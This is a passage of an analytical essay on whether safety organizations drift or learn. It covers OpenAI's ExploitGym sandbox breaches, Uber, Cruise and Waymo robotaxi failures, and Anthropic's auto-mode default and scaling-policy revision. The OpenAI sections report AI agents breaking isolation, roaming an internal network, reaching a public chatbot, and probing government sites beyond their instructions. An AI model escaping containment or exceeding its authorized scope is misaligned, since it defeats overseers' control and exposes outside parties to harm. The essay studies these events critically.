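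OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers. A filter that stops a model from hacking also hides how well it can hack, and the company needed to know that before deciding which protections a released model should have. But this reason doesn't justify every missing safeguard. Monitoring an agent without intervening doesn't lower its score, and a reviewer could block attempts to leave the sandbox without interfering with the intended task.

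Running tests without the safeguards used in its products was OpenAI's ordinary standard. The company acknowledges that its research work often lacks them, and there is no evidence that it once applied them to tests like ExploitGym and then stopped, so their absence was not a deviation from its own earlier standard. Isolating the agents, however, was a stated requirement, and agents had already broken that isolation in May. If OpenAI departed from its own standard, it did so by continuing the work after people inside the company had seen the isolation fail.

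A standard can also become less safe without changing. OpenAI says it based its sandbox controls on its understanding of the threat at the time, but its models were becoming more capable. It also let some ExploitGym agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and those allowed to reason longest were the most likely to use the message board. An auditor who looked only for relaxed rules could miss a rule that had stayed the same while the agents got better at defeating it.

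### The pauses in August and September

OpenAI became much more willing to stop after the breach. On July 25 it halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The business journalist 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of this work had resumed but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company had another reason to slow down, since it thought a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

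A second lapse came on September 20. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today)'s *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to restart it. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed.

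On September 25, the company then announced that it was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Training and evaluation stayed paused until October 1, and OpenAI has since written new rules for escalating alerts and halting work.

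OpenAI considered the September lapse less serious than the earlier incidents, yet it responded much more strongly. In June, agents had been moving through the internal network, and their run continued. In September, one agent reached a chatbot, and within days OpenAI stopped most work on its best models. An organization that had grown used to escapes would be expected to respond less strongly to the later, less serious lapse.

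Still, the isolation had now failed in May, July and September, so the repairs after each failure had not prevented the next. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported another problem that OpenAI disclosed just before it announced the September pause. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. They did not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies involved.

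After the August announcement, 刘 noted that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had paused for safety or because training was going badly, and that some people suspected marketing. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reported that in late September OpenAI cancelled the release of a new version of Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization. This decision is harder to explain as publicity, because OpenAI gave up a product. Staff had first seen a similar failing in late May, and this time OpenAI treated it as a reason not to go ahead.

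## Do robotaxi programs show the same pattern?

Robotaxi companies in the United States have to report crashes and safety defects to the government, so outsiders can follow some of their decisions more closely than OpenAI's. Uber, Cruise and Waymo all expanded their cars' autonomy in steps, and all had to stop or retreat after something went wrong. Some of their failures resemble NASA's much more closely than others.

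### Uber takes out the second operator

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

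Uber relaxed its staffing standard in October 2017, five months before the crash, by cutting the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until then, one operator sat at the wheel while the other followed the system's output on a laptop and labelled unusual events. The company said the second operator had been there to handle data, not for safety. That may have been an accurate job description, but a colleague in the next seat also made it harder for the operator at the wheel to watch a show on a phone.

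Removing the second operator could have been reasonable if Uber had checked how well the remaining one coped. Uber could have done this using the car's camera, which filmed the operator. But the NTSB found that Uber rarely reviewed what its operators were doing, and that removing the second operator had worsened the effects of this weak oversight. Uber therefore had little evidence that lone operators were paying attention, beyond five months without a fatal crash.

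Other decisions at Uber were also tolerable only with an alert person at the wheel. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers had also built in a one-second delay before the car reacted to an emergency, to prevent hard braking for false alarms. Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving. These separate decisions used up the same safety margin, as in Rasmussen's account of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster.

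Operators who looked at their phones against instructions showed what Snook calls practical drift. The staffing change was official, but no long technical argument about a known anomaly preceded it, as one did at NASA in Vaughan's account. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time, so it had little formal process for accepting risks. The lack of these safety roles was a serious fault, but it was not a departure from an earlier standard.

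When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two operators back in each car and monitored them in real time. Prosecutors charged the operator in the fatal crash but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She is a clear example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Cruise expands across San Francisco

In June 2022, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

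City officials had asked for a slower expansion. The fire department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars obstructed its crews, for instance by blocking fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he voted for the expansion because he believed the technology could make roads safer.

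The commission expanded permitted robotaxi operations on little evidence, but it is hard to show that it or Cruise abandoned an earlier standard, because no permit condition limited how many fire engines the cars could block. The state also quickly restricted Cruise after a collision. A week after the vote, a Cruise car and a fire engine on an emergency call collided, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then had Cruise halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

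This interim restriction reduced the number of cars on the road but did not change how they drove. On October 2, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran into her and stopped. The software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The fire department's reports had shown that the cars handled unusual situations badly, but they had not identified this fault. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to a later California Assembly paper, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

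*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used federal crash reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024 to identify crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Cruise's cars had 41 of these while operating without a driver, 38 of them in 2023. The service also grew most that year, and Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so these counts do not show whether the rate rose.

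In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to examine the company's conduct after the October crash, reported that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash. Managers planned to rely on a video to show regulators what had happened, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that anyone had intended to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash to influence an investigation.

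The facts were well known inside Cruise, and the company left them out of what it told the government, so this was not structural secrecy. The omission was closer to the misconduct the presidential commission thought it had found at NASA than to the process Vaughan described.

### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a better test because it has the longest record and has kept expanding. It began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. California enlarged the area where Waymo's cars could operate that same month, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). In Northern California, that area had previously covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose.

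Freeway driving exposed Waymo's cars to a hazard that city driving had not prepared them for. Construction crews close lanes and ramps with signs and cones, then work on foot where traffic normally moves at full speed. From April 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into these closed areas.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | One entry into a construction zone in Phoenix | Waymo's committee began its review on April 20 |
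| April 19 | Five more entries in Phoenix | Interim restrictions on freeway driving |
| May 18 | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo halted freeway rides on May 19 |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem | Recall, published June 17 |
| June 25 | Cars began returning to freeways with new software | Riders' freeway trips resumed from July 29 |
| November 5 | Three cars entered a closure south of San Francisco | See the next row |
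| November 6 | A car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic | California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused freeway rides elsewhere |

The account of events up to June is Waymo's own, from a recall report published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In the April events, cars failed to recognize signs for closed ramps and drove past them into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures.

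On May 18, by contrast, the cars drove between the cones that separated open lanes from closed ones. According to the recall report, the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, a passenger said that the car went through the cones "and then sped up". A highway patrol car chased the Waymo, with someone shouting at it to stop, until the Waymo left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. The recall report mentions no collisions or injuries in the April and May events.

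The April measures may therefore have worked as intended without solving the problem. A list of planned closures can keep a car away from a closed ramp, but it does not help the car interpret cones it encounters on the road. NASA reasoned just as narrowly in 1985, when it blamed a failed nozzle joint on a weak leak check and placed no restriction on the similar field joints.

Waymo responded more strictly the second time. In April, freeway driving could resume once the mitigations were in place. In May, the committee halted it until Waymo had identified and dealt with the root causes. Waymo told Fox Business that it expected to resume the routes "soon" (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*), but riders waited about ten weeks.

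The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo cars equipped for driverless freeway travel. In a recall of this kind, Waymo formally declares that its software has a safety defect and then updates the software. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, no customers have to take cars in for repair.

### The return to the freeways

In its June 17 recall report, Waymo described the remedy only in general terms and promised details once it was in use. NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) provided them on July 2. Waymo had started updating cars on June 16, begun to resume freeway operations on June 25, and updated every driverless car by June 29. Riders could take freeway trips again from July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo may have used the month in between to test the repair without paying passengers.

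The changes matched the faults Waymo had found. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone anyway. The remote help was a sensible backup because it did not depend on the car avoiding the mistake.

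The report does not explain how Waymo knew that these changes were enough. It contains no test results, no count of construction zones the updated cars had passed safely, and no threshold for reopening the freeways. Waymo states on its safety website that it checks every new software version against acceptance criteria before release, so it may well have had such evidence. But it asked the public to accept the repair without seeing that evidence. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes the company's statement that service would resume across its entire area, "including areas with construction". Waymo could have kept the cars away from construction at first and removed that limit later.

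Waymo's permitted territory was growing at the same time. In its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed in January, Waymo asked the CPUC to approve a passenger safety plan for the larger territory that the DMV had allowed, including San Diego and Sacramento. The CPUC (2026) approved the plan on August 14, about two weeks after riders returned to the freeways. A company can reasonably expand in one respect while it repairs a fault in another, but the state was letting Waymo carry passengers in a larger area before the freeway repair had much of a record with passengers on board.

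On November 5, three cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The recall software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement would not have applied that day if the car detected no construction.

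On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from driving or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called these operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides outside California too, its second nationwide freeway pause of the year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

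The November failures are worse for Waymo than those in May in one respect. In May, an interim restriction had failed, and interim measures are always incomplete. In November, cars entered a construction zone after Waymo had reviewed the root causes, updated the whole fleet and told the regulator what it had changed. The repair may still have helped. Waymo's cars had entered closed zones 13 times in little more than five weeks in the spring, whereas the November order cited three entries after more than four months back on the freeways. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars had become less likely to make the mistake without knowing how many closures they passed in each period.

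Waymo declared the entries a defect and twice took its cars off the freeways, whereas NASA decided its anomaly was acceptable, raised its erosion limits and kept flying. Waymo's stated condition for returning also became stricter between April and May. However, Waymo was repeatedly confident that its latest repair was good enough. It came closest to normalizing the problem in November, when, according to Potter, it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". By then there had been at least 16 entries in seven months.

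### School buses and floodwater

Waymo also kept operating after its first fix failed to stop its cars from illegally passing stopped school buses. In the United States, drivers generally have to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars would stop, or begin to stop, and then drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its sign. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 violations by late November 2025, at least five of which happened after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while buses were loading and unloading, but the company declined. Waymo filed the recall on December 10.

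The report's explanation of the defect mentions features designed to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles. If those features made the cars set off too early, the fault partly resembled the one on the freeways, where the software put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of a construction zone. In both cases, the software would have followed a sensible rule when another rule mattered more.

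The flooding problem began differently, when an empty Waymo car came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20, 2026 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps the same day, but the final remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall (NHTSA, 2026).

These interim restrictions were not enough either. TechCrunch's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026) reported that Waymo had paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of flooding, about a week after announcing the recall. A weather limit works only if someone knows in time that a street is about to flood, and a street can flood before the company updates its maps.

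### Koopman's three strikes

Months before California acted, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had made the same mistake with floods, school buses and construction zones. Each time, Waymo said a quick fix had handled the problem and kept operating, and more incidents followed. Each recall also came only after prominent news coverage, though Koopman acknowledges that this does not prove the coverage caused the recall.

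Koopman thinks a company that put safety first would have started investigating on April 11, after the first construction-zone event, and been ready to stand down without waiting for five more. He also argues that temporary operating restrictions are hard to get right, because the company has to know where every flood and road closure is, and the car will encounter any it misses. He suspects that Waymo trusts its ability to track these hazards too much. He also asks why Waymo did not treat the quick fixes as recalls from the start, since it eventually acknowledged all three faults as safety defects.

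Koopman and the journalist Junko Yoshida wonder in *Weekly News* whether Waymo is waiting for the public to get used to repeated recalls. That would be normalization of deviance by the public, but they are speculating and give no evidence that Waymo has such a plan.

Koopman asked in June why anyone should believe that Waymo's next fix would work. The November incidents strengthen his case, because the repair that failed was a full recall remedy rather than a quick fix. They also suggest that haste alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since Waymo spent more than a month on the recall software and had a senior board review the problem, but still did not solve it.

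Koopman's argument has a gap, because outsiders hear mainly about the quick fixes that fail. A fix that works produces no further incidents, no headlines and often no recall. Waymo might have made three bad quick fixes out of four, or three out of a hundred. Koopman himself asks how many other incidents and fixes the public has never heard about. Until Waymo answers, the three failures show that its checks on quick fixes were inadequate for these hazards, but not how often its fixes fail.

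It is also unclear how much a company should do after a single event. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, and if it stopped part of its service after every anomaly, it would hardly operate. But a car driving into a closed work area is more serious than most anomalies, since the people inside have reason to think traffic can't reach them. The committee's meetings began nine days after the first event. Even a quick review of that event might have prevented some of the next five.

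### The case for Waymo

Waymo has much better evidence of safety than Uber or Cruise had when they expanded. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes causing injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas. It calculates a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death. These are the company's own calculations, but it has to report the crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

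Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo has had to report even slight contact, so a simple count would make Waymo look worse than it is. The researchers read the description of each crash and excluded those a reasonable person would not have reported. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024.

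Their figures also show that Waymo's rate of these crashes fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles between 2023 and 2024, while its driverless mileage rose from roughly 9 million to 40 million. The human rate barely changed. Waymo had only 16 of these crashes in 2023, so part of the improvement could be chance. But this is not the record one would expect if the program's safety margins were eroding across the board. Teoh and colleagues concluded that Waymo was maintaining its level of safety as its operating envelope expanded.

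Defenders can also describe the recalls as ordinary engineering. No test program can reproduce every arrangement of cones and signs, so some faults will appear only in service, and a responsible company then reports and fixes them. Waymo stressed that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving in May, notified regulators and chosen to file the recall. It could also get new software to every affected car in two weeks, which no one can do with human drivers. But cars that share software also share its faults, and seven of them made much the same mistake in one day.

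Waymo also argues that waiting for perfect technology would lead to more deaths. It cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a strong argument for having robotaxis on the road, but it does little to justify a particular return to the freeways. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways and still serve city streets, where its record is excellent, as it did for ten weeks.

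### A good average and a bad hazard

The best evidence for Waymo's safety does not cover freeways, where the construction-zone events happened, so those events do not contradict it. The 82% figure comes from comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers on surface streets. Waymo leaves freeways out because its cars have not yet driven enough miles on them for a reliable comparison, and Teoh and colleagues also excluded them.

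The figure also counts only crashes. A car that drives through a work zone and hits nobody adds miles to the record without adding a crash, so a near miss of this kind slightly improves the average.

Even if the comparison did include freeways, a rare hazard would hardly affect it, even a serious one. At Waymo's published rates, its cars had about 182 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected from human drivers. If all 13 of the construction-zone entries over six weeks in April and May had injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen to 195, and the reduction would have fallen to about 81%.

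The average crash rate also doesn't show who bears the risk. Most of the benefit goes to passengers, pedestrians and other drivers on city streets, while the danger from this fault falls mainly on construction crews and the police who protect them. A lower overall rate doesn't help a worker whose closed lane has become less safe. Teoh and colleagues make the related point that a crash rate below that of human drivers does not by itself mean a service is "safe".

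Human drivers also enter closed lanes and pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's cars might do so less often per mile. Nobody has published a comparison of the two rates for freeway construction zones. If it favoured Waymo, the 16 entries would look less alarming, but they would still breach Waymo's own standard, since the company classed such entries as a safety defect.

Waymo cannot meet California's conditions for returning to freeways with average performance figures. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will then review the evidence and decide whether freeway driving can resume, a decision Waymo made itself in June.

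## How can drift be told apart from learning?

Koopman counted Waymo's response to flooding among the company's failed quick fixes. Engineering Ethics Blog's *Autonomous Cars Need Waymo Time Out for Floods* (2026) instead called the episode "normal engineering" and praised Waymo for suspending service in several cities even though this reduced its revenue.

The main objection to the drift hypothesis is that people could disagree in the same way about almost any step in autonomy. A careful organization should relax its limits as evidence accumulates, because the first limits on a new technology are partly guesses and overly cautious ones have downsides too. But learning and drift can leave similar records, in which a company loosens its strict early rules and gives a reason for each change. After an accident, anyone can describe such a record as drift.

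### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was more predictable than it was. Someone who reads NASA's files today knows to look for O-rings. The engineers and managers at the time also had to worry about parachutes, engines and many other dangerous parts, and they didn't know which would fail first. Vaughan relied on documents from before the accident, which kept witnesses from reshaping the story, but she still chose to study the O-rings because they had failed.

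Studying only disasters also leaves it unclear how well drift predicts them. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of organizations running a dangerous technology will have a disaster, and that investigators would find a history of loosened standards in 90% of those. If 80% of the organizations that never have a disaster also loosened their standards, finding such a history raises the estimated chance of disaster only from 5% to 5.6%. If only 20% of them did, the chance rises to 19%. The warning value of drift therefore depends on how common it is among organizations that come to no harm. Nobody knows how common it is, because nobody investigates those organizations as thoroughly as the presidential commission investigated NASA.

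Barkett and colleagues say they chose three disasters, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, because studying normalization takes detailed internal records, which organizations that have had no disaster keep to themselves. They add that their cases show how such processes work, "not how often they end in failure". This is a fair reason to use the cases as illustrations, but the cases give less support to the larger claim that AI developers are predisposed to drift toward failure, which depends partly on how often organizations under similar pressure avoid it.

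### Is the concept too elastic?

The review of 33 studies that Barkett and colleagues cite does not solve this problem. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found normalization of deviance in every industry they covered. But they were almost certain to find it, because they searched for papers that used this term or close variants and excluded papers that did not discuss the idea. Their review shows that researchers in many industries find the concept useful, but not that the process is common in those industries.

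Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge that the idea has had little testing. Of the 33 studies they reviewed, 21 used secondary data and another seven were case studies. They did not grade the studies' quality, because most were conceptual and the usual tools did not apply. They describe their model of the process as preliminary and untested, and they call for experiments and direct observation in workplaces.

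The meaning of the term has also widened. Vaughan applied it to official decisions that were reviewed and signed. Sedlar and colleagues apply it to people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures, suffer no harm and become less sensitive to the risk, which is closer to Snook's practical drift. *Normalization of deviance*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, extends it to a teacher who sets a deadline but lets everyone hand in work late. On a definition this loose, nearly every institution has normalized some deviance, so the concept can't explain why a few have disasters.

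A more serious objection is that no evidence could count against the theory. A supporter can say that the organization normalized the danger if engineers raise an alarm and the work continues, or point to structural secrecy if nobody raises one. Barkett and colleagues come close to this problem when they write that the process is invisible to the people undergoing it, because an insider's denial is then no evidence against it.

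Drift can be told apart from learning when someone can check the facts independently. Sedlar and colleagues describe research by Dillon and others which found that NASA reported fewer anomalies as missions accumulated before each shuttle loss. The researchers thought NASA no longer considered some anomalies worth reporting. The falling count alone could also mean that repairs had worked. But investigators could inspect the booster joints, and damage there had become more frequent, so learning cannot explain why NASA worried less about it.

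### What Barkett and colleagues propose

Barkett and colleagues look for the conditions that produce normalization, and argue that AI developers show all four mechanisms they list. They attribute production pressure to competition among a handful of companies and rivalry between the United States and China, which make a safety test an obstacle if it might delay a release. False assurance comes from good benchmark scores and from earlier releases that caused no catastrophe. As evidence of structural secrecy, they cite safety researchers who left and said publicly that their employers put products first.

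Barkett and colleagues consider weakened independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. AI companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. The companies also hold much of the expertise needed to check them. The researchers compare this to the 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

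Most of this evidence concerns the conditions under which AI companies make decisions. Pressure and weak oversight make drift more likely, but a company can face both and still keep to its standard. Researchers who resign in protest may also see their employer differently from those who stay, though that doesn't make them wrong.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the departures and policy changes they cite would also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions. They concede that people in AI are far more aware of such risks than people at NASA or Boeing were. They doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures remain, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

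Their most useful contribution is a test that could prove them wrong. Researchers would collect successive versions of AI companies' safety policies and compare the dates of the changes with outside events. The changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are normalizing deviance. Normalization would also make the wording more permissive and entrench clauses that let a company adjust to its competitors, while learning would refine or strengthen the thresholds at which safeguards apply.

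The timing will be hard to interpret, because AI companies release models and publish safety findings so often that most policy changes will follow both. Researchers would have to decide beforehand which events count and how soon a change must follow, so that they can't choose whichever event suits their theory. Testing the prediction about wording by counting every relaxation as drift would misclassify cases where a company had learned that a limit was too strict. Policies also reveal little about whether employees follow them.

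### When competition is the reason

When a company loosens a policy after a rival's release, it may be responding to competition rather than normalizing deviance. It may think the danger is as great as ever but find that its old standard now puts it at too great a disadvantage. This explanation, based on incentives, is broader than amoral calculation because it includes companies that break no rules and argue their case in public. Such a company may even believe that falling behind a less careful rival would make everyone less safe.

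Barkett's timing test cannot separate incentives from normalization, since both predict changes after competitive events. People's beliefs about the risk are better evidence. NASA's engineers and managers came to regard eroded O-rings as acceptable, whereas a company responding to incentives may lower its own standard while still maintaining that safety requires the higher one. A response to incentives can also become normalization over time, if people who accepted a risk reluctantly later forget why they were reluctant.

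### Five questions for a single decision

Five questions can help people judge whether a particular step is justified, which a trend across many policies cannot settle. People can ask them before anyone knows how the step will turn out.

1. Did the organization write down its standard for the step beforehand? A standard chosen after the results are in can be set wherever the results happen to fall.
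2. Does the evidence bear on the hazard in question? Waymo's comparison with human drivers, for instance, leaves out freeways.
3. Does the comparison go back to the original baseline? NASA's O-ring reviews mostly looked back only to the damage they had last accepted.
4. Could the result have led to a refusal? If the organization would have gone ahead whatever the evidence showed, the review was a formality.
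5. Has the organization ever reversed a step? Learning should sometimes bring bad news, so limits that only ever loosen are a reason for suspicion.

Five good answers do not prove that a step is safe, because a company can write down a very easy standard and meet it, and even a sound test can miss a rare fault. If a company has published nothing on a question, the answer is unknown, which is not the same as a failure. But it is reasonable to expect an answer from a company that asks the public to trust a step.

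### Claude Code's default and Waymo's freeways

The strongest point in favor of Anthropic's August 2026 decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code is that its evidence was relevant. The company tested the feature on dangerous commands and prompt injection, the hazards it is meant to reduce. Its standard for success is less clear. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called the original approval rule "a safe default" and offered auto mode as a safer alternative to running with no checks. By August, the company was comparing auto mode with an average user, not with the careful user assumed in the original rule. Anthropic published that standard together with results that met it, and has not disclosed whether it set a pass mark before testing.

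The experiment with paid testers could have favoured manual approval, though it is not clear that Anthropic would have accepted that result. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic telling an audience the month before that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", although she may already have seen the results. There is no public example of Anthropic widening Claude Code's default permissions and then narrowing them again, but it has tightened auto mode, for instance by adding a category of actions that the classifier should never approve. The August decision looks more like learning than drift. There is less public evidence to support the next step. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but the test data it had published were specific to Claude Code.

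Waymo's return to the freeways in June and July 2026 has to be judged on what the company knew then, because the failures in November could make even a careful decision look careless. Waymo had made its return conditional on addressing the root causes "appropriately", but the company itself would decide what that meant. The most prominent safety evidence did not concern the hazard that led to the recall, which was cars entering construction zones. On June 24, the day before the cars began to return, Waymo (2026) published an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles, but the data ended in March, before the first of those entries. Relevant evidence is also hard to collect. According to EVMagz, the Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann said that critical events are rarer on freeways, so the company used simulation and closed-course trials as well as real driving.

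Waymo does better on the other questions. It kept to its original baseline by classing the entries as a defect rather than as tolerable. Its Safety Board was also willing to withhold a decision. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the board asked on June 1 for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones, and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo has also reversed steps, restricting freeway driving in both April and May. These actions suggest that it had not come to accept the fault. But the report does not describe who approved the return to freeways or what result would have prevented it, and without published test results, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had good evidence that the fault was gone.

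### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's most disputed change was to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers all its models. The first version, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required for each level of dangerous capability. It also committed the company to pause development or delay release if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. The change loosened the conditions under which Anthropic may build and release more capable models, including more autonomous ones, though it gave no AI agent new permissions.

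In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

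Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, presents it as learning. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the old policy was distorting the company's judgment of risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. This is a serious argument, because a strict rule can encourage people to redefine what counts as a violation. But it also supports giving the decision to someone who would not be hurt by stopping or slowing down, and Anthropic could have tried that without dropping the commitment.

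Critics object most to the broken promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the earlier commitments and that future ones now deserve less trust. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firm commitment. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for making the promise.

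Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, take a more favourable view overall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not keep. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But they worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

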